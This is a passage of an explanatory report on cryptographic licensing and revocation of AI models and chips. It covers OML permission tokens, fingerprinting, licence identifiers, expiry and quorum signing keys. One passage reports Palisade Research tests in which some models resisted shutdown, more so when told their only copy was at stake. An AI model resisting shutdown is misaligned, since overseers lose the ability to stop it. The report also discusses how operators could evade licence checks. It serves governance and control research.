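AIGovTool and Nvidia's blueprint both hide the weights from the operator. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder problem of making a model work only with its owner's permission when the operator can read and change every weight. OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", where "loyal" means that the model enforces its owner's rules on use before it answers.

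To ask the model a question, x, a user calculates a short code from the question, such as a hash, and sends the code to the owner. If the owner approves, it uses a secret key to calculate a *permission token*, p, from the code. The user gives both x and p to the modified model. The token works only for that question, so a user can't get a token for translating a menu and use it for something else.

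Cheng and colleagues define what the modified model must do in terms of the original. M(x) is the original model's answer, and M′(x, p) is the modified model's. The definition also requires a way to measure the distance between two answers.

- *Fidelity*: if p is the right token for x, the distance between M′(x, p) and M(x) is at most a small tolerance, u.
- *Protection*: if p is any other token, the distance is greater than r, where r is larger than u.

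The modified model also mustn't take much longer to run than the original.

The protection condition only requires r to be larger than u. If r were just above u, a model could satisfy both conditions while giving unauthorised users only slightly worse answers. A company selling access might accept that, but a regulator worried about weapons would need r to be large enough to make the unauthorised answers useless.

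Loyalty also conflicts with privacy. A hash lets the owner issue a token without seeing the question, so a hospital could keep its patients' records to itself. The owner can still refuse people who haven't paid or whom it has banned, but it can't pick out and refuse harmful questions, such as one about a nerve agent, because it sees only the hash.

### Why a signature check is not enough

The obvious way to build M′ is to put a signature check in front of the model. The program runs M if the token carries a valid signature for this question, and otherwise returns nothing. This gives perfect fidelity, but the protection lasts only until the operator finds and deletes the line that checks the signature, which leaves the original model. The operator doesn't have to forge a signature, so the strength of the signature scheme doesn't matter.

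Scrambling the weights and using the permission to unscramble them doesn't solve the problem either. The operator could no longer just delete the check, but could pay for one authorised query and save the weights once the program unscrambles them. An enclave prevents this by hiding the unscrambled weights. Without an enclave, Cheng and colleagues want the check to be built so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it would cost as much as training the model again.

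Under this definition, a licensing scheme succeeds if an attacker who has the modified model and has collected N authorised answers can neither build a separate model that matches the original on new questions nor produce a working token for a new question. Three theorems set limits on how far this is possible.

No OML scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries, because they could keep collecting answers until they had learned everything the model does. A built-in licence can therefore make copying harder but can't rule it out.

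**Protection through ideal obfuscation.** Cheng and colleagues prove that an OML scheme with both kinds of resistance exists if nobody can forge tokens and if *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists for the type of model in question. This technique rewrites a program so that it still works but reveals very little about how. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. A built-in licence is therefore possible in principle if these conditions hold, but known methods of this kind are far too slow for a large neural network. Obfuscation also can't protect a model simple enough for an attacker to learn from a few answers.

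**A limit on queries.** The last theorem estimates how many answers are too many. Let d be the *pseudo-dimension* of the type of model, a measure of how many different patterns it can fit. An attacker wants a copy whose average squared error is at most ε, and wants to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. The attacker can do this with about

N = C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

authorised answers to random questions, where C is a constant. An owner who wants to prevent copying therefore has to stop issuing tokens at some point below a limit of this form.

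Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of answers the attacker needs. A larger network generally has a larger d, so it can answer more questions before a copy becomes possible. If C were 1, d were 10 billion and ε were 0.1, the limit would be about a trillion answers. Cheng and colleagues don't give a value for C, so the formula shows how the limit changes with d and ε, but it can't be used to calculate the limit itself.

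Staying below the limit doesn't make a model safe from copying. The theorem describes an attacker who knows only the type of model and its answers. A real attacker could train a freely available model on the licensed model's answers, and might need far fewer of them. But the theorem also assumes that the attacker can find the best-fitting model of the right type, which may be impractical. Its most useful lesson for licensing is that a query budget also limits copying, but only if the owner counts all customers' queries together, because customers can pool their answers.

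Cheng and colleagues also compare ways of building the scheme with existing tools. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The operator could run an encrypted model and get an encrypted answer, which only the owner could decrypt. This method has strong mathematical guarantees, but it makes the model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. Building the check into the model's code with ordinary obfuscation barely slows the model, but a determined attacker may be able to remove the check.

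The OML paper's other main option is a trusted execution environment (TEE). The paper ruled this out for models with billions of parameters on the grounds that suitable GPUs weren't available, but Nvidia's confidential computing mode has since made them available. For now, the only practical way to stop a large model from answering without permission is therefore to hide its weights in secure hardware, which gives up the openness that OML was meant to preserve.

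### Fingerprints and penalties

OML 1.0, the system that Cheng and colleagues actually built, is designed to catch people who use a model without permission and fine them afterwards. Its developers call this approach "next-day security", and it doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

Before releasing a model, the owner trains it to give particular responses to secret phrases, called *fingerprints*. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, promises to request permission for every public query, and deposits money as collateral. Investigators then pose as customers and send the secret phrases. If the service gives the secret response and the host hadn't requested permission for that query, the host can lose its deposit. In a longer 2024 white paper with the same short title, Cheng and colleagues explain that every copy carries its own fingerprints, so the owner can tell which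 licensee leaked it.

If a host hides a share α of its queries, the chance that it escapes detection in n independent tests is (1 − α)^n. With 100 tests, that chance is about 0.003 per cent for a host that hides 10 per cent of its queries and 37 per cent for one that hides 1 per cent, so small-scale cheating takes much more testing to catch.

In the experiments, a model with about 7 billion parameters could carry around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. When it carried up to 2,000, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. That is fairly good if the host isn't trying to remove them, but the losses weaken the tests. If half the fingerprints no longer work and the investigators don't know which, the chance that the host hiding 10 per cent escapes 100 tests rises from 0.003 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. A host who wanted to remove the fingerprints would presumably do more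 damage than ordinary fine-tuning does. Two hosts could also compare their copies' answers and withhold any that differed.

The larger problem is that investigators can test only services they can reach. A criminal group that runs a stolen copy on its own machines offers no public service to test and has paid no deposit. Even a host that has paid one might give it up for something it valued more. OML 1.0 is better understood as a way of gathering evidence to enforce a legal licence than as a cryptographic licence. It could help developers get paid, but it does little to prevent harm from a model that is dangerous to run even once.

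### What one licence covers

A licence also has to identify what it permits. Suppose a company has a licence for a model and starts a thousand copies of it, fine-tunes one, compresses another, and moves an agent from a server in Dublin to one in Frankfurt. Whether the company needs new licences depends on which identifier the authority put in the original licence.

| Licence tied to | A thousand parallel copies | Fine-tuned version | Compressed version | Agent moved to another server |
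|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | One licence covers all | New licence | New licence | Same licence |
| Key held in an enclave | One licence per enclave | Same licence, unless the enclave also checks the hash | Same licence, unless the enclave also checks the hash | New licence |
| Session certificate | A thousand licences | New licence if the certificate names the weights | New licence if the certificate names the weights | Same licence only if the certificate's private key moves too |
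| Responsible person | One licence covers all | Same licence | Same licence | Same licence if the same person remains responsible |

A hash of a model's weights identifies one exact file, so it works well for a list of approved models but badly for a list of banned ones. An operator could change one unimportant digit in a banned model's weights and get a completely new hash. Exact matching also causes problems for honest operators, because compressing the weights from 16 bits each to four changes nearly every stored number, although the model may behave almost as before. An authority could deal with this by running the compression program itself on the approved weights and adding the new hash to its list, provided the program always produces the same output.

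Fine-tuning deserves more caution, because it can remove a model's safeguards. Operators often fine-tune by adding a small extra file and leaving the original weights unchanged, so the enclave has to hash everything it loads, or the altered model will pass as the approved one. An authority might also want to know where a fine-tuned model came from. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents a proof of concept that uses secure hardware to verify a model's integrity and origin. With reliable records of this kind, an authority could approve a family of models, such as every version made from one parent with an approved training program and approved data.

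Approving a model by its hash doesn't limit how many copies the company can run. This matters if the danger comes from scale, as it would with automated fraud. The authority would have to add an allowance for total use.

A licence tied to a key inside an enclave limits the number of machines, because each enclave has to attest and receive its own permission, but it doesn't limit the number of agents. One server can handle hundreds of conversations at once, and withdrawing its licence would end them all. An agent that had already moved to another server would carry on under that server's licence. Such moves are routine. The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that even a single conversation can jump between chips in different parts of the world.

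**Session certificate.** To stop one agent and leave the others running, an authority needs an identifier for each session. The model's weights can't serve as the identifier because they are the same in every copy. The software that runs the model would have to create a new private key for each session, keep it in the enclave, and obtain a certificate for it. The enclave would also have to prevent two sessions from using the same key, or a company could run a thousand agents on one certificate.

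However, a session is easy to replace. An agent differs from other copies of the same model mostly in its instructions and its record of what it has done, which may be little more than a text file. If the authority stopped an agent, the company could copy that file into a new session and apply for a new certificate. To prevent this, the authority would have to link each certificate to the company behind it and refuse suspicious applications.

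The number of certificates could be very large. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose developer says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would need about a million certificates a day, or 12 a second. Computers could easily issue that many, since Petrie's design for chips with many security circuits assumes about 23,000 signatures a second. But no regulator could examine a million applicants a day. A more practical rule would let the main agent's session issue certificates to its sub-agents, with no more permissions than its own, and make them all expire when its own certificate does.

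### Which agent did it

Arbel and colleagues call the fourth identifier in the table, the responsible person, *thin* identity. It connects every AI action to a human who may have to answer for it. They compare it to the rules that require banks to know who their customers are.

They illustrate the need for it with an imagined case from 2030. An AI assistant offers to speed up a homeowner's internet connection, and the homeowner agrees. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a group of small open-weight agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the agents has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs list an agent that nobody claims, and the small agents no longer exist.

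The name in the log is useless as evidence, because any program can be given any name. A signed certificate would be harder to fake and would be traceable to whoever applied for it. Arbel and colleagues cite *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 proposal by Alan Chan and others, as one approach that could solve the thin problem. But people have reasons to avoid being traced. Setting up many agents is far easier than setting up many companies, and the applicant for a certificate may be a front for someone else. The small agents in the story might also be running from public weights on unlicensed hardware.

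*Thick* identity is more ambitious. It divides the AI systems themselves into separate agents, each with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the one that caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues argue that penalising people isn't enough, because even a careful owner often can't predict or monitor what an agent does.

No technical identifier in the table corresponds to a thick agent. Seventeen copies working on one task might share a goal and count as one agent, or one of them might come to pursue a different goal. An agent might also keep its goals and memory when its developer replaces its weights, so the same agent would have a new hash. Observers can't settle these questions by reading a model's goals from its weights, or by watching its behaviour, since two copies can behave alike for different reasons.

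Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which some models resisted being shut down. Those models resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. This is indirect evidence that withdrawing a model entirely could provoke more resistance than ending one of its sessions.

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the problem with a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, which would be owned by humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every official action would need the company's digital certificate. The owner would give this certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share power only with AIs that have the same goals, because a badly chosen one could waste the company's money or break the law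 in its name. A-corps whose managers chose badly would eventually run out of money and computing power. Over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent that the law could deter with fines.

The certificate makes clear who is legally responsible, but unlike a licence that controls a chip or a decryption key, it doesn't determine whether an AI can run. An AI without a certificate can't sign a valid contract, but an agent that breaks into a network doesn't need a valid contract. Arbel and colleagues suggest making A-corps compulsory at points such as access to computing power. The certificate would then work more like such a licence, because a data centre could refuse to run an agent that lacked one. Their claim that competition would sort AIs into coherent groups is an untested economic prediction.

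Thin identity combined with session certificates seems a more realistic aim for licensing. An authority could use the hash to decide which model may run, the enclave key to decide where, and the session certificate to stop a particular copy, with a named person responsible for all three. The authority could then stop the agent that was making unauthorised bank transfers, but it wouldn't know whether any of the other 499 instances, which have the same weights and perhaps the same shared memory, were about to do the same.

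## Revocation, outages and what still runs without a licence

Before an authority can stop that agent, or the chip it runs on, it has to end a permission it has already given. It could do this in four ways:

- It sends a *stop command*, a signed message telling the device to shut down.
- It publishes a *revocation list* of cancelled licences, which devices check before they continue.
- It refuses to renew the licence, which then runs out.
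- It withdraws a decryption key, so the operator can't unlock the model's weights again.

A stop command reaches the chip only if the operator lets it through. Signing the command doesn't help, because the operator can block it without forging anything. Petrie points out that the authority may not know where the chip is, and that the owner may have shielded it from radio signals or never connected it to a network. By contrast, an operator gains nothing by blocking a licence renewal and can't produce one without the authority's private key.

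A revocation list has the same weakness as a stop command if the device will accept an old list. Designers could make the device halt unless it received a newly signed list every week, but the list would then function as a renewal. Its one practical advantage would be that a single signature could serve a million devices. Each device would need a reliable clock to check whether the list was new.

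Withdrawing a key takes effect only the next time the model starts, so the key also needs a time limit if the authority wants to stop a model that is already running.

### How long a licence should last

An authority can't recall a licence it has already issued, so the speed of revocation depends on how much licensed time the device has left. If each licence lasts T and the device holds s unused licences, it can run for up to (s + 1)T after the authority decides to stop it. This worst case occurs when the device has just started a licence. With 7-day licences, the maximum is 7 days if the device holds no spares and 35 days if it holds four.

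An honest company that loses contact with the authority also relies on its spare licences. If the connection fails just as the current licence is ending, a company with no spares must stop at once, while one with four can continue for 28 days. Each spare gives an honest company another week to repair the connection, but it also allows a dishonest company another week of unauthorised use.

Early renewal improves this trade-off. Suppose each licence lasts T days from issue, and the device replaces it with a new one every R days. The device then always has at least T − R days left, and never more than T. Renewing a weekly licence halfway through guarantees 3.5 days of cover, and renewing it daily guarantees six.

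| Arrangement, with 7-day licences | Longest run after revocation | Guaranteed cover in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal at expiry, no spares | 7 days | None |
| Renewal at half-life | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| Daily renewal | 7 days | 6 days |
| Four spares, topped up whenever the device starts a new licence | 35 days | 28 days |

If the authority guarantees an honest operator five days of cover, it also gives a dishonest one at least five days, however often the device renews its licence.

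The figures for early renewal depend on the new licence replacing the old one. In Petrie's designs, each licence instead adds to the remaining allowance. A chip that added a full week halfway through a one-week licence would hold 10.5 days of permission, so the authority would have to issue smaller top-ups. Storing seven one-day licences would have the same effect as daily renewal, but it would use up a fuse every day. Over five years that is about 1,800 fuses, far more than Petrie expects existing chips to have.

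Power cuts reduce the cover further. A chip with four spare licences can keep running after four power cuts but not a fifth, and chips that use nonces need new licences immediately after one. Petrie's example has a million chips with a thousand security circuits each. If a fault restarted them all, they would need a billion licences. An authority equipped for the normal rate of 23,000 signatures a second would take about 12 hours to issue them.

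Short licences also mean more work for operators, especially at air-gapped sites. Petrie and Aarne suggest bringing licences in through a *data diode*, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, without letting any data out. This would work for stored licences but not for nonces. Long licences delay repairs as well as revocation. If the authority uses licences to make operators install firmware updates, a device with a three-month licence can run without a security fix for three months.

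### Stockpiling

The limit of (s + 1)T is useful only if the authority knows s. Suppose a regulator sends every chip a licence each week without checking whether the chip has used the last one. A chip that runs every other week builds up 26 unused licences in a year. If the regulator stops signing after that year, the chip can run for another six months.

Petrie proposes that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. The chip already keeps a permanent record of the last licence it started, and can include that record in a signed attestation report. A regulator that allowed four spares would send licence 9 only after the chip had proved that it had started licence 5, so the store could never hold more than four unused licences.

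This limits how many licences an operator can stockpile but not how long it can keep them. An operator could leave the chip off for a year and then use the four weeks of stored running time during a ban. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to detect operators who secretly leave chips idle. Putting an end date on each licence would solve the problem more directly, if the chip had a reliable clock. An operator who had stolen the chip's attestation key could also build up a larger stockpile by reporting unused licences as used.

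Nonces make it harder to hoard licences, but a chip that adds each new licence to its allowance could request ten one-week licences in an afternoon and hold ten weeks of permission for as long as the power stayed on. To prevent this, the authority would have to limit how many licences it issues to each device per week.

### What happened with web certificates

Websites provide the best evidence of how revocation works at scale. If someone steals a site's private key, the *certificate authority* that signed the site's certificate can revoke that certificate before it expires. For years, browsers could check for revocation through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The browser asked the authority's server about the certificate and received a signed answer, typically valid for a few days.

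When a certificate status server didn't answer, a browser could either reject the certificate (*hard-fail*) or accept it (*soft-fail*). ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, explains why browser makers all chose soft-fail. Connections to the status servers sometimes failed for innocent reasons. For example, hotel networks often blocked those servers until a guest logged in, even though the login page itself needed a certificate. Under hard-fail, an attacker could also have taken down many websites by overloading one status server.

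Soft-fail made the checks almost useless. An attacker has to intercept the visitor's traffic to exploit a stolen key, and can then usually block the status request too. An earlier post, ImperialViolet (2012), called these checks "like a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Chrome stopped making most of them and instead sent out a short list of important revocations through its automatic updates.

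A licensed chip that kept running whenever it couldn't reach the authority would have the same flaw, because the operator could disconnect it from the network. The chip has to hard-fail, meaning that it stops working without authorisation, so a licensing scheme has the same problems that worried browser makers. An attacker who kept the licensing servers offline for long enough could shut down every data centre that depended on them.

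Certificate authorities and browser makers increasingly rely on expiry rather than revocation. In April 2025 their joint standards body voted to cut the maximum life of a web certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, and no member voted against. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) notes that authorities don't consistently revoke certificates on time, even when the rules require it within 24 hours, but calls expiry dates and browsers' enforcement of them "incredibly reliable".

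In January 2026, Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, went further and offered all its users certificates that last 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). According to ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, these certificates don't include an address where a browser could check for revocation.

Certificate authorities are dropping OCSP. Let's Encrypt switched off its service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, since each request revealed to the authority which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. The service was also a burden to run, with about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as lists. Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, also planned to drop OCSP but postponed this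 to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

Short lifetimes work only if renewal is automatic. McPherrin says that Let's Encrypt has no plans to make six-day (160-hour) certificates the default, because not everyone has automated renewal. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, its renewal program Certbot normally renews a certificate when a third of its life remains, or when half remains if the certificate lasts less than ten days. A program that tries once a day has about 30 chances to renew a 90-day certificate before it expires, but only three to renew a six-day one. Weekly AI licences would give operators about as little time to fix a failed renewal as the shortest certificates on the web.

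This history is good evidence that expiry works better than revocation when the check protects the device's user, as a browser's certificate check does. A licensed chip would check licences on behalf of a regulator, while held by an owner who might want the check to fail. The success of short-lived web certificates therefore doesn't show that a chip's lock would withstand tampering by its owner.

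AI licensing would also lack some of the safety margins of web certificates. A website can switch to another certificate authority if its current one fails, but a chip with a single authority's key wired into it can't. Certificate authorities can renew automatically because they mainly have to confirm that the applicant controls a website. A licensing authority may want to investigate a company, which could take longer than the licence lasts. It would probably have to renew weekly licences automatically unless an official had flagged the operator.

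### The harm of stopping

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to pick out brain scans that may show a stroke. At 3 a.m. the model stops because a clerk at the licensing authority entered the wrong device ID. Doctors can still read the scans, but they no longer know which to read first, and a patient who needs urgent treatment may wait longer.

If chips halt during a long computation, the main harm is lost work. A company that trains a model on 10,000 chips and saves its progress every hour could lose nearly 10,000 chip-hours if the chips halted just before a save. One expired licence could halt them all, since the chips in a large training run usually have to wait for each other. It would help if all the licences in a cluster expired together, with enough warning for the software to save its work.

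Licences at different sites should expire at different times. If every licence in a country expired at midnight on Sunday, a failure at the authority that evening could shut down the whole country's AI chips.

The authority's own mistakes can cause such a failure. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) describes a recent example. Let's Encrypt discovered that some of the certificates linking its new root keys to its older ones lacked a field the rules required, so it stopped issuing certificates while it corrected its configuration. VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* reports that the halt lasted from 18:37 to 21:03 UTC, nearly two and a half hours. Let's Encrypt didn't revoke the websites' own certificates, which still met the rules, but it signalled to renewal software to replace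 the affected ones early.

Websites with unexpired certificates could keep running during the halt. If a licensing authority had the same problem, and its weekly licences expired evenly through the week, about 1.4 per cent of devices would stop if they renewed only at the last moment. If they renewed halfway through each licence, none would stop except chips that used nonces and happened to restart. The extra time left on the licences also makes it easier for the authority to be careful. Let's Encrypt could stop signing as soon as it found a problem, but an authority would be under pressure to keep signing with a system it no longer trusted if stopping would soon shut down hospitals.

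Political disagreement could also cause a mass shutdown. In a design by Aarne and Petrie, a group of governments must all sign each update to the rules on the chips, and each update expires after a limited time, such as three months. If the governments can't agree on the next one, every device locks. A government that had secretly found a way round the lock on its own chips could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

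Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of governments, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. The number can't be too small, because if one government's signature were enough, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres.

### Alternatives to an immediate halt

A chip could slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires. Ma, Forzani and colleagues argue in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) that a full shutdown disrupts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricted different parts of its memory system while it ran calculations typical of language models.

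When Ma and colleagues made the chip's main shared cache (a store of recently used data) eight times slower to respond, the model wrote its answers 80 per cent more slowly but read prompts at almost the same speed. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size instead slowed the reading of prompts by up to 80 per cent but hardly affected the writing of answers. A licensing scheme would need to combine restrictions to slow down both. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

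An 80 per cent cut in chip speed would let a hospital keep a slow version of its service, but a smuggler could compensate by replacing each normal chip with five slowed ones. At the 1 per cent speed in RAND's proposal, the smuggler would need 100, but the hospital's service would probably be useless. Ma and colleagues are mainly concerned with an AI model that misbehaves, where slowing the model down gives people more time to investigate. Moderate throttling is better suited to that than to enforcing a licence against the chip's owner.

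A *grace period* lets the chip run at full speed for some time after the licence expires. A dishonest operator can treat this as a longer licence, so a grace period of g raises the longest run after revocation to (s + 1)T + g. An honest operator gets a clear warning that something is wrong, but an alarm two days before expiry would give the same warning without the extension. A grace period is more useful if, during it, the chip can only save its work and shut down properly. The chip must also record that it has used the grace period, or the operator could restart the chip to get another.

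The flexHEG designers propose a *baseline ruleset*, a set of computations that the device will always perform, even without a licence. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights, because it limits what an authority can take away from chip owners. They suggest two kinds of permanent permission. One would allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, so that nobody could join many clusters for a large training run. The other would allow workloads that an authority had signed as safe, such as a named model with its safeguards in place, or a common scientific simulation.

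The limit on cluster size seems much better suited to controlling training than deployment. A training run needs fast connections between its chips, but a thousand copies of a finished model can run separately on a thousand small clusters. A cluster large enough to run a hospital's model may also be large enough to run an agent that commits fraud.

Errors in the baseline are a more serious problem. If a flaw let operators run forbidden workloads under the baseline rules, the authority could publish a correction but couldn't reliably make anyone install it. A device that refuses an update normally loses its licence, but it would still have the baseline, which needs no licence. Permanently approving a model has the same drawback, because if the model later turned out to be dangerous, refusing to renew licences would no longer stop it. Petrie and Aarne add that the right level for the baseline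 is hard to choose, since a generous one leaves the authority little control and a strict one is barely different from a full halt.

For a hospital, a long licence for a specific model seems safer than a permanent right to run it. A 90-day licence renewed halfway through its term would guarantee 45 days of cover, which is enough time to fix most mistakes, and the authority could still withdraw the model within three months. Aarne and Petrie expect baseline rulesets to be too difficult for early versions of flexHEG, but think designers could perhaps add them later.

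### One device, one model or everything

| What the authority wants to stop | What it needs to know | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| One device | The device's ID and a reason to refuse it | All other work on that device |
| One model everywhere | The hash of every version, and which model each licence covers | All harmless uses of that model |
| All licensed computing | Nothing about particular devices or models | Everything outside a baseline ruleset |

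Stopping one device is technically the easiest, because the authority only has to leave one ID out of the next round of licences. Ansari gives the example of a chip diverted to another country. The authority has to learn of the diversion and also know who else the operator is working with, or the operator can move its work to another licensed machine.

This kind of revocation could also help governments trust each other. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government that wants to evade an agreement claims to have lost some of its chips. If it could prove that nobody was issuing licences for those chips, other governments would have less reason to worry. But Petrie and colleagues point out that it is much easier to prove that a licence exists than that one doesn't. The authority can show a signed licence to anyone, but a government that wants to prove there is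 no licence needs reliable records of everything the authority has signed.

To withdraw one model everywhere, the authority needs licences that name the model and a way to recognise its compressed and fine-tuned versions. If it licenses only chips, it has to find out which chips are running the model. It could ask operators in the licence application, but they could lie. Withdrawal also takes as long as the best-supplied operator's licences last. If most companies have no spare licences and one has four, the model could still be running after 35 days.

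Stopping everything requires the least information, because the authority only has to stop signing licences. The pause button in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is meant for training runs above a certain size, but withholding a basic chip licence would stop all other work too. The pause also wouldn't be immediate. With weekly licences, no spares and renewal only at expiry, half the chips would still be running after three and a half days. Companies with large stores of licences would run for longest, so a rumour of a pause would give everyone a reason to stockpile them.

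Aarne and Petrie suggest separating the chips used for AI research from those used to run finished models, particularly in critical systems. Governments could then halt the research chips while the others kept running under a baseline ruleset that didn't allow research. Hospitals could stay open during a pause in AI development, but the pause would not stop a dangerous model already running on the exempt chips.

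## Who holds the signing keys

Whoever holds the authority's private key makes all these decisions. A key-holder can do harm by licensing a system it should have stopped, or by refusing a licence to someone who has done nothing wrong. Safeguards against one of these abuses often make the other easier.

### Five possible authorities

| Authority | Who can refuse a licence | Who can issue one wrongly | Who answers for mistakes |
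|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Its officials, or ministers who instruct them | A careless or bribed official | The regulator, in its own country's courts and parliament |
| Chip maker | The company, or a government that orders it to | An employee, or managers who want to keep a customer | The company, to courts, customers and shareholders |
| Model developer | The developer | The developer, for a customer who pays well | The developer, mainly under its contracts |
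| Group of states | Enough members to prevent a quorum | Enough members to form one | Governments, mostly to each other |
| Public blockchain network | Enough voters, or whoever controls the software | Enough voters, or anyone who exploits a bug | Possibly nobody |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a national regulator might take on this role. Companies would notify the government before very large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need prior approval, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The regulator could also use independent tests to decide whether a company may deploy a finished model. A cryptographic licence could enforce that decision. A company refused a licence could go to court, but a foreign government would have little way of knowing whether the regulator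 was secretly licensing its own country's untested military systems.

A chip maker has some of this power even if someone else signs the licences. If the firmware contains the authority's public key, the maker can sign new firmware containing a different key. The maker's home government can also pressure the maker. An American order to Nvidia could affect chips in dozens of countries whose courts and voters have no say in American policy.

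A model developer can control its own model closely. In the OML scheme, for example, the owner approves every question separately. Cheng and colleagues criticise today's closed AI services because their owners can filter questions, alter answers or replace the model without the user's consent. OML would prevent the owner from replacing a model that the user already has, but the owner could still refuse to approve a competitor's questions. A developer is also poorly placed to stop its own dangerous model, because it would have to refuse itself a licence.

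States could share the work in two ways. Belfield proposes an international agency that would check each country's regulator, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement that would bar states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. Each company would still deal with its own government. Alternatively, several governments could jointly sign each licence or set of rules, which would give them direct control over individual chips.

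Either arrangement would give a lot of influence to the few countries where the chip industry is based. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear-related equipment subject to export controls. In the flexHEG design, the assembler puts the governments' public keys into each device, so a country that hosts the assembler could insist on being one of the key-holders.

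### Sharing the key

A *quorum signature* is valid only if at least k of n key-holders take part. In the simplest kind, each key-holder signs separately and the chip counts the signatures. A *threshold signature* instead uses one private key divided into n shares. The shares are like points on a straight line. Any two points determine the line, but one point alone doesn't show where it crosses the vertical axis. If the key is the crossing point and nine governments each hold a different point on the line, any two of them can work out the key. A six-government quorum uses a curve that takes six points to determine. In a well-designed scheme, each government uses its share to calculate part of the signature, so nobody ever has to assemble the whole key.

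Threshold signatures suit chips with hardwired keys, because each chip needs only one public key and the governments can replace their shares without changing it. If a government leaves the group, the others can issue themselves new shares and delete the old ones. But an ordinary threshold signature looks the same whichever members signed, so the group needs separate records to show who approved a bad licence.

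In any k-of-n scheme, k members can issue a licence and n − k + 1 can block one.

| | 1-of-9 | 6-of-9 | 9-of-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members needed to issue | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Members needed to block | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Keys a thief must steal | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Lost keys that end licensing permanently | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Chance of success if each member answers 99% of the time | Almost 100% | 99.9999% | 91.4% |

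The number of members needed to issue a licence and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1, which is ten for a group of nine. Making it harder to issue a licence wrongly therefore makes it easier to refuse one wrongly. A 5-of-9 scheme protects equally against both risks because either action takes five members, and the only way to reduce both is to add members.

The last row assumes that every member wants to sign and that their failures are independent. If nine members each answer 99 per cent of the time, all nine will answer 0.99^9, or 91.4 per cent, of the time. At least one would be missing for a total of about 32 days a year. A device that renews its weekly licence halfway through can wait 3.5 days for the missing member to come back. A member that refuses on purpose is a much bigger problem, because waiting doesn't help.

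Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG licence could need a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If any one is enough, a user loses access only when every government refuses. Aarne and Petrie recommend this rule as a protection against abuse, but it lets a smuggler get by with only one friendly government. If all must sign, a smuggler has to persuade every government, but any one of them can shut down anybody's chips by refusing.

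The effect of requiring unanimity depends on whether governments are signing restrictions or licences. Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every government to approve a change to the rules on the chips, so the government most willing to take risks limits how strict the rules can be. If every government had to approve each licence, the most cautious one would decide who could use a chip. A treaty could reasonably use different thresholds, such as unanimity for new restrictions and a majority for routine renewals.

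States could also have different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on enough votes to block a decision alone, since the others could otherwise agree on a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly in one country. If a decision needs k of n votes, they put the number required to block it at n − k, which is one too low. When a decision needs six of nine votes, for example, a state with three can't block it because the others still have six, so it needs four. Smaller states could act as a bloc with a single key.

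Large quorums also make it harder for governments to agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for themselves. Any two groups of six drawn from nine governments share at least three members, so the new rules and the secret extension could both be valid only if at least three governments had signed both. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each government's private key inside a guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign anything that conflicted with an earlier document. They leave the details to future research.

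### Stolen keys and destroyed keys

Someone who stole the authority's private key could issue unlimited licences, and the theft might go unnoticed for years because those licences would be indistinguishable from real ones. If every copy of the key were destroyed, the loss would be obvious within hours. With weekly licences and no spare keys, every chip would then stop permanently within seven days.

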